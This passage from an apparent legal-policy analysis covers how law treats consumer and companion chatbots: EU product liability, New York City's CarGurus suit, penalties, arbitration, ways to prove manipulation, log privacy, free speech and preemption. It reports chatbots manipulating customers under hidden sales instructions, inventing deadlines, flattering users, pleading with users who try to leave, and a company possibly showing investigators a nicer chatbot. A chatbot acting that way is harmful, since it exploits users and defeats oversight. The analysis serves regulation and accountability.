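A developer whose model is built into someone else's chatbot counts as the manufacturer of a component. A company that sells the finished chatbot under its own name counts as a manufacturer too, and the victim can recover the full amount from either. Neither can exclude this liability by contract with the victim. Once the claim looks plausible, the claimant can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

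The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized harm to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. A user who developed clinical depression because of a companion chatbot could have a claim, and so could someone who lost family photographs after a support chatbot gave the wrong instructions for resetting a laptop. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so neither the student who bought an unsuitable protection plan nor a customer denied a refund could use it.

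Companies may argue that bad advice is information, not a product defect. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble still excludes information as such.

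A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its replies are the software's behavior, and the developer can make dangerous replies less likely through training and testing. This argument is more convincing for a companion chatbot that encourages dependence over thousands of messages than for a chatbot that gives a single wrong number. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, although a federal judge allowed some product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

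The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. To recover financial losses, Europeans must therefore rely on national contract and negligence law and on consumer law remedies.

### New York City's suit against CarGurus

In October 2026 New York City sued CarGurus, a website for comparing cars from different dealers. Kalmowitz (2026) reported the case in *CarGurus Sued By New York City For Allegedly Lying About Dealership Prices* on October 19, the day before the city proposed its rule on automated customer service. The city accuses the company of deceiving consumers with junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot, according to the announcement carried by Newsroom America. The city still has to prove these allegations.

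The company had already changed its fee practices. Zulovich (2026), in *CarGurus*, reports that a new policy for dealers took effect on July 14, and that by the end of that month 90% of used-car listings included disclosed fees. The change may limit what a court orders CarGurus to do in future, but it does not resolve claims about earlier listings or the chatbot.

The case matters because it applies an ordinary consumer law to what a sales chatbot tells shoppers. It will probably not decide whether truthful but manipulative pressure is illegal. The city's law bans both deceptive and unconscionable practices, but according to WilmerHale, the city's consumer agency cannot challenge a practice as unconscionable until it completes a lengthy rulemaking. The agency therefore has to argue that the chatbot is deceptive. A bill introduced on November 12 would let the agency act faster against practices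 that unfairly exploit a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability or experience.

Public authorities also avoided the question of manipulation in other recent actions. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, chiefly because it lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational software to small businesses, over what it promised buyers about earnings and refunds. Both authorities chose violations they could document without analysing how conversations affected people.

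State attorneys general have focused more directly on what chatbots say. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over harm to children. Kelley Drye reports that 42 attorneys general have also warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot replies may violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws. The warning has no legal force, but a company that received it would find it harder to claim later that it could not have foreseen the harm.

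### Who can enforce, and what a breach costs

In California, only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, while SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. In the EU, regulators can impose fines based on a company's annual sales.

| Rule | Who enforces it | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | Public prosecutors | $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |
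| New York City's proposal | The city's consumer agency | $525, $1,050, then $3,500 for each later violation |
| California's SB 243 | Injured people | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, disclosure duties | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
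| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | National authorities; the Commission in large cross-border cases | 6% of worldwide turnover if the Commission acts |

The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would require member states to set maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned for certain cross-border cases. The main reason to replace the current directive, according to the same commentary, is to allow central enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

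The total penalty under the American laws depends on how a court counts violations. If the invented company from the discussion of deflection rates had ten million contacts a year, one million customers would give up on $20 refunds it owed them, and it would keep $20 million. The company would pay at most $5,000 if a court treated the lack of a route to a human as one violation, but the theoretical maximum would be about $10 billion if the court counted one violation per customer. No court would impose that much. In a 1973 case about door-to-door sales of encyclopedias, California's Supreme Court counted one violation per customer deceived, but under different statutes.

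A penalty deters a company that cares only about profit if

q × P > G

where q is the chance that an authority catches and punishes the company, P is the amount it then pays, and G is what it gains from the violation. With a one-in-ten chance and a gain of $20 million, the payment would have to exceed $200 million. A 6% ceiling allows that only for companies with annual turnover above about $3.3 billion. Raising the chance of detection can therefore do as much as raising the maximum fine, and it avoids ruinous penalties for the few companies that get caught.

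The FTC has less enforcement power than its prominence suggests. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of obtaining refunds directly through federal court. Its $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon relied partly on a separate statute about online subscriptions that allows penalties, but no similar federal statute covers manipulation by chatbots.

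Private lawsuits let people enforce the law when public agencies lack the money or interest to do so. Protect Borrowers' *Holding Corporations Accountable by Empowering Everyday New Yorkers* (2026) points out that only the city's agency can enforce New York City's current consumer law, and argues that residents should be able to enforce it themselves. In October the mayor announced plans for a bill, the POWER Act, that would let consumers, workers, tenants, nonprofits and small businesses sue.

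Companies fear that fixed damages encourage lawsuits over technical mistakes. Damages of $1,000 for each missing notice could bankrupt a small operator whose users suffered no harm. SB 243 reduces this risk by requiring an actual injury, but that also makes its disclosure rule hard to enforce privately, because few adults could show how a missing notice injured them. It may be fairest to let public authorities penalize companies for missing notices and exits, which inspectors can find on their own, and to let customers sue when they have lost money.

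### Why small losses rarely reach court

Moffatt's case took 15 months from the first refund request to the decision. It was feasible because the tribunal charged only C$125, worked entirely from documents and did not require a lawyer. Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30," and even with a tribunal like this one, few people would pursue a $20 refund.

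Class actions make small claims practical to bring. One customer sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, so 100,000 losses of $20 become a claim for $2 million, which is enough to attract a lawyer. But many American companies include an arbitration clause in their terms, requiring customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax they had paid on a phone advertised as free. California law treated many bans on class actions in consumer contracts as unconscionable, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. Two years later, the Court enforced a similar clause against merchants suing American Express, even though proving one claim would have cost more than the claim was worth.

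Arbitration does not help people with small claims who never file. A 2015 CFPB study found only about 25 consumer arbitration claims a year for $1,000 or less in the financial markets it examined. Defenders of arbitration say that it is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit and that companies often pay most of the fees, which can be true for a customer with a few thousand dollars at stake.

Some lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual claims at once, so that the company owes a fee for each. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, at a cost of roughly $9.5 million in fees. Companies have since rewritten their arbitration clauses to process such claims in batches. Mass filing also depends on lawyers finding the victims, and people who do not know that a chatbot manipulated them will not answer an advertisement for claimants.

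An arbitration clause can also undermine SB 243's right to sue, since an adult who accepted a companion app's terms may have to arbitrate. Minors have a better chance of getting to court because California generally lets them cancel contracts. Public authorities are not parties to the terms, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing. Only public authorities can enforce AB 1609, so arbitration clauses will not block its enforcement, but customers cannot enforce it themselves if prosecutors choose not to.

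EU law is more favorable to consumers. Clauses that force them into arbitration are often unfair and therefore not binding, and approved consumer organizations can seek compensation for a whole group, including for breaches of the AI Act. The organizations still have to pay for the cases and find evidence.

### Proving manipulation when every conversation differs

Moffatt could prove a single false statement with a screenshot. An authority that accuses the electronics shop needs more evidence, because the shop can dismiss one bad conversation as a rare malfunction. The authority can combine several kinds of evidence.

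Stored transcripts are the most direct. The authority can demand a random sample, so the company cannot select flattering examples. If the chatbot uses a forbidden tactic in a share r of its conversations, the chance of finding it at least once in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A tactic that appears in 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of turning up in a sample of 300. The authority would need a larger sample to estimate how common the tactic is, and its staff would have to agree beforehand on what counts as pressure.

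Investigators can also test a chatbot by posing as customers. They might script a customer whose laptop has just been stolen, run the script through the shop's chatbot several hundred times, and count how often the chatbot invents a deadline. De Freitas and colleagues tested farewells from companion apps in this way. Such tests don't require the company's cooperation, but a company could recognize the investigators and treat them better than real customers. Uber did something similar when it showed a false version of its app to officials it suspected of enforcing local rules. Comparing the test results with stored transcripts of real customers' conversations would expose the different treatment.

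A third method measures how much the sales instruction affects sales. The authority has the company randomly assign customers to a version of its chatbot with the instruction or one without it. Suppose 30% of 2,000 customers buy the €240 protection plan from the version with the instruction, and 18% of another 2,000 buy it from the version without. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 15. Among 100,000 customers, the instruction would have produced about 12,000 extra sales, worth €2.9 million.

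About 40% of the 30,000 buyers bought because of the instruction, but this evidence cannot identify which ones, and each of them may sincerely believe they wanted the plan. A court could order the shop to offer every buyer a refund. The comparison also proves only that the instruction influenced customers, not that it manipulated them, so someone still has to find out what caused the difference.

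Internal documents can help with that. The system prompt shows what the company told the chatbot to do, and sales targets and bonuses show what the company rewarded. Companies routinely compare versions of a product on real customers, so they may already have run the experiment that an authority wants. In its case against Amazon, the FTC alleged that the company internally called its Prime cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. According to Kelley Drye, the FTC ordered companion-chatbot companies to provide comparable material, including how they use personalization and support their public claims about safety. New York City's agency can issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale notes.

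A shared system prompt could also help customers who sue as a group. American courts allow class actions only if the members' claims have enough in common, and a company would argue that no two conversations were alike. If the same hidden instruction shaped every conversation, the customers have a common question that a court can answer once.

Missing evidence should count against the company that controlled it, as it did against Air Canada. Otherwise, companies have a reason not to test their chatbots. Legislators could adopt a presumption like the one in the Product Liability Directive, so that any company failing to produce its prompts or test results would have to prove its chatbot did not manipulate anyone.

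### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Proof of this kind depends on records of conversations in which people may have mentioned an illness, a debt or a divorce. The longer a company keeps these records, the more there is for thieves to steal and for lawyers in other people's cases to demand. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete, because newspapers suing over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until September. The court later required it to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

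Recording conversations can break the law. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a federal court in California let a wiretapping claim proceed against a company whose AI had taken a customer's telephone order for a Domino's pizza, because the company could allegedly use the calls to improve its own products. European data protection law limits storage to what a stated purpose requires, so a company could not justify keeping every chat forever just in case it someday needs evidence.

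Some of the best evidence contains no personal data, which reduces the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy. A company can keep each system prompt, model version and sales target for years without exposing any customer. It can delete transcripts much sooner. A shop might keep them until the period for returns and complaints ends, and longer only if the customer has raised a dispute. Companion apps hold more intimate conversations and usually make fewer decisions about their users, so they should delete transcripts sooner than shops do.

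Customers could also hold the record themselves. At the end of a chat, the company would send them a copy with a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The company could then delete its own copy, and the customer could prove months later what the chatbot had promised. This would have helped Moffatt as much as his screenshot did, but it would not give an authority a random sample of everyone's conversations. To provide one, the company could keep perhaps 1% of its chats, remove names and account numbers, and bar its marketing staff from using them. A shop with a million chats a year would have 10,000 for investigators to draw from. Some customers would remain recognizable from the stories they told, so the sample also needs a deletion date.

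## Free speech, federal preemption and other legal limits

A company accused of breaking an American chatbot law can challenge the law itself by arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes, or that federal law overrides the state's rule. It might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Requirements to label a chatbot or provide a human agent should survive most of these challenges, but bans on particular kinds of emotional message are much more vulnerable. President Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws does not void them, because an executive order cannot cancel a state statute.

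### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the app's developer and Google for wrongful death and defective design, among other claims. The developer asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the developer cited decades of precedent and compared its chatbots to the characters that players meet in video games. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the developer argued that courts had consistently dismissed such claims against media companies, even over a minor's suicide. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their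 son's death.

Garcia replied that a chatbot's output isn't speech unless a person meant to communicate something by it. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes how she relied on an older case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners had tried to assert his right to free speech. The court answered that Blackie could "clearly speak for himself." The comparison helps Garcia only if the chatbot is the speaker. A developer can instead claim that its own staff speak through the chatbot, or that users have a right to hear it.

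On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to a news report on MTSU's First Amendment website. But she also found that the developer could assert its users' right to receive that output. The second finding may matter more in later cases, because if users have a right to read what a chatbot writes, a state needs a good reason to forbid it, whoever the speaker is.

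*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the developer had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The developer and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

Supreme Court precedent leaves room to argue either way about whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court gave video games full protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's selection of posts as expressive, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the selection would still be expressive if the company left it to an AI.

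A shop that uses a chatbot to deliver its own message is the speaker, just as it would be with a leaflet. Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot's words and failed. A company that accepts its chatbot's words as its own can claim free speech protection, but mostly the weaker protection that courts give to commercial speech.

### The tests for commercial speech and compelled notices

Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, such as the electronics shop's false midnight deadline. Truthful commercial speech about a lawful product, such as the shop's remarks about the customer's stolen laptop, has some protection. To restrict it, the government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

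Courts apply a separate test to laws that require businesses to give notices, and it is easier for the government to meet. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to disclose this. Under this test, a required notice must contain "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the advertiser's own services. It must also be reasonably related to preventing deception, and it can't be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

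In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against two notices that California required from pregnancy centers. Licensed centers, many of which opposed abortion, had to tell clients about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply the easier test to this notice because it concerned someone else's services and a highly controversial subject. Unlicensed centers had to state that they were unlicensed. Although this was a plain fact, the Court rejected that notice too, because its 29 words, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a short advertisement, and the state had no real evidence that anyone had been misled.

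Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate noncommercial speech based on its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses.

### An AI label

California's case for the label in AB 1609 is strong. "You are chatting with an AI" is short, true and about the company's own service. The harm is real, because customers do mistake fluent software for employees. The Supreme Court has also suggested that a state may require paid charity fundraisers to disclose their professional status.

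The company's best argument is that the label is unduly burdensome because it drives customers away from a service just as good as a human's. It could cite the telephone experiment, in which disclosure sharply reduced sales. But the Court in *NIFLA* was concerned with notices that drown out the speaker's message. A true statement that puts customers off doesn't do that, and the lost sales suggest the information matters to them.

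Labels on companion chatbots are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Someone writing a story with a fictional character isn't obviously receiving commercial speech, so a court might refuse to apply the more lenient test for required commercial disclosures. California's SB 243 also requires reminders to take a break, which are advice rather than facts. Requiring a statement that a chatbot "may manipulate you" would be even riskier, because companies would dispute it. Requiring "We earn a commission on these hotels" would be much safer, because it is a factual statement.

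Court rulings on disclosure laws have been mixed. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that xAI failed to get an injunction against California's training-data disclosure law and appealed.

### A ban on emotional pressure to stay

California's SB 1119 and New York's 2026 law restrict chatbot replies such as "I'll be so sad if you go." Because these laws restrict replies based on their content, a company would ask for strict scrutiny and cite *Brown*. In that case, the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the state's studies showed at best a correlation with aggression. De Freitas and colleagues ran true experiments, but they studied adults, and the effect they measured was another minute or two of chat, not lasting harm to a child.

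The state would do better to describe the rule as a limit on a sales method. In *Ohralik* (1978), a lawyer visited an 18-year-old car-crash victim in hospital to sign her up as a client. The Supreme Court let the state punish him without proof that he had harmed her, because in-person pressure can push people to answer before they have time to think. A companion app that profits from longer sessions does something similar when it pleads with a child who is trying to leave. The comparison is imperfect because *Ohralik* involved a proposed contract, whereas many of the chatbot's pleas are only for more conversation.

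A narrow rule therefore has the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge. A ban on asking for money to preserve the relationship fits *Ohralik* closely. A ban on pleading after a user says goodbye fits less closely, but it still lets the chatbot discuss any subject at other times. New York's bans on flattery, personal opinions and playing fictional characters are much broader and would probably have the worst chance.

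New York's age-check requirement also raises a free speech problem. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, based on the state's power to keep sexually explicit material from minors. But New York's law requires checks before adults can have ordinary, lawful conversations. The state can answer that adults who refuse a check lose only certain features and can still use the chatbot.

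The closest ruling on design came in September 2025, when the federal appeals court for California reviewed the state's law on addictive social media feeds for minors. It left most of the law in place but blocked a provision that hid "like" counts by default, because it considered that provision a restriction on content. By that reasoning, SB 1119's limits on session length and notifications are safer from a free speech challenge than its limits on what the chatbot writes.

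### A duty to provide a human agent

AB 1609 requires companies to make a person available but doesn't dictate what that person tells the customer. Courts generally treat such a duty as a regulation of conduct, even if fulfilling it involves talking. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a federal law that put their funding at risk unless they gave military recruiters equal access, which included sending out notices for them. The Court held that this speech was incidental to the required access.

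AB 1609 should easily survive a free speech challenge. A company could argue that choosing how to communicate with customers is part of speaking to them, and that forcing it to hire people to speak is worse than forcing it to add a sentence. But that argument is too broad, because it would also threaten rules requiring a staffed emergency line.

The parts of New York City's proposal that go beyond access to a person are more vulnerable to legal challenge. The city would penalize repeated unresponsive or irrelevant answers, and an irrelevant answer is not necessarily misleading. The city's best defence is its theory that failing to provide promised help is deceptive.

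### What the executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies several ways to press states:

- the Attorney General must set up a task force to sue over state AI laws;
- the Commerce Department must list "onerous" laws, and states on the list can lose some federal broadband money;
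- other agencies must consider grant conditions, such as a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money;
- the heads of the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC must consider or explain how federal rules displace state ones.

None of this voids a state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law, but Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that "federal law" here means acts of Congress, treaties, and regulations that agencies adopt under powers Congress gave them. It doesn't include a president's instructions to the government's own staff. The funding conditions could still work without a court ruling if a state would rather keep its grants than its chatbot law.

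The order also told White House advisers to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. That exception would spare most companion-chatbot laws and rules for benefits agencies. It doesn't mention AB 1609, which protects customers of all ages. The exception applies only to the proposed legislation, so the task force can still sue over a child-safety law.

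ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, and California and New York have enacted major chatbot laws since then.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. Its claims include compelled speech, vagueness and interference with interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block. Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

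That argument has little bearing on chatbot laws, because requiring an AI label or a way to reach a human doesn't make anyone consider race or sex. xAI's compelled-speech claim is easier to reuse against these laws. The commerce claim has been weaker since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

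The case could delay Colorado's new rights to notice and human review, which begin on January 1, 2027. In April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended its deadlines in the case until it decides a new injunction request from xAI, which xAI must file within 28 days after Colorado completes its rules. The court's pause on enforcement lasts until 14 days after that decision and also covers violations of the replacement law.

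### The FTC's theory

In July the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI to pursue their objectives, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal deceives them. A state law that requires such steering would conflict with the federal ban on deception, and the FTC describes it as "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

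Even under this theory, most chatbot laws are safe. Labeling a chatbot as AI makes the conversation more accurate, and offering a human agent doesn't change the chatbot's output. The FTC's main target is Colorado. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) notes that the proposal casts doubt even on the state's narrower replacement law. In *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the firm expects states to respond that transparency and risk-management duties can coexist with honest disclosure.

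The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency can't displace state laws that Congress has left alone, and that its proposed policy statement would unconstitutionally make it the judge of which answers are accurate. Fentonmiller (2026) objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. A policy statement lacks the force of law, so the FTC would have to persuade a court in an actual case.

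The theory could be more useful against companies than against states. A shop that secretly instructs its chatbot to push protection plans is also steering answers away from what the customer wants. The FTC's reasoning about ideology applies at least as well to a hidden sales target, and courts have far more experience policing commercial deception. According to Arnold & Porter, a disclosure buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

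### What Congress could displace

Congress could override state chatbot laws but had not done so by October 26, 2026, according to Addicting Info. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft followed in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as its sponsors. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws.

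Whether a state chatbot law survives would depend on the wording of the federal preemption statute. The table compares the House draft with a hypothetical act that would displace every state law specifically about AI.

| State or local rule | House draft | Hypothetical broad override |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels | Probably survive, as rules on use | Displaced |
| Human agent (AB 1609) | Survives | Unclear, because it also covers phone menus without AI |
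| Limits on replies to minors | In doubt if compliance requires retraining a model | Displaced, unless Congress exempts child safety |
| Colorado's notice and human review | Probably survive | Probably displaced |
| General consumer protection law | Survives | Survives |

The last row matters because states already apply general law to AI companies. IAPP reports that on October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their ordinary laws on unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. A federal act aimed at AI-specific laws would probably not block these suits, so companies would press Congress to cover general laws as they apply to AI, which would remove far more protection.

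### Airlines and banks

Some federal laws already limit what states can require. The Airline Deregulation Act overrides state laws related to an airline's "price, route, or service". The Supreme Court has used it to block state consumer protection claims against airlines, while allowing passengers to sue for breach of contract. An American in Jake Moffatt's position would therefore do best to argue that the chatbot's answer became part of the contract. Airlines could also challenge AB 1609 under the Act, though the federal appeals court for California has interpreted "service" narrowly to mean things like schedules, not help for customers.

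Federal law preempts state laws that significantly interfere with national banks' federal powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to judge whether a state law does so by comparing it with the laws in earlier cases. AB 1609 seems to impose only a modest burden, but a bank could litigate for years over whether the interference is significant.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

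Section 230 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false review on a shop's website, the shop is generally not liable for it. The protection does not apply if the company itself is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

Section 230 doesn't seem to protect a chatbot's reply, because the company's system composed it, often in words nobody else had written. In 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing that generated text goes beyond selecting or organizing other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. The defendants in *Garcia* sought dismissal on First Amendment grounds and did not invoke Section 230.

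A company's best argument for immunity is that a model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, as a search engine does when it displays an extract. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a customer's review word for word, but weak when it invents a refund policy, because no outside author supplied the false part. In *Roommates.com* (2008), a housing website lost its immunity for questions it had written and for profiles it had built from the answers, and a sales chatbot does much more of the writing than that website did.

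Companion apps with characters written by users are harder to classify. For example, a user might create a jealous boyfriend character that later threatens another user who tries to leave. The first user wrote the character's description, but the app's model wrote the threat. A court could shield the company from liability for hosting the description and still hold it liable for the threat, especially if the company trained the model to prolong conversations.

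Section 230 does not protect a company that fails to label its AI or provide a human agent, since those duties concern the company's own service. Congress could settle part of the uncertainty about liability. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers. The First Amendment would still limit such suits if courts decide that the harmful replies are protected speech.
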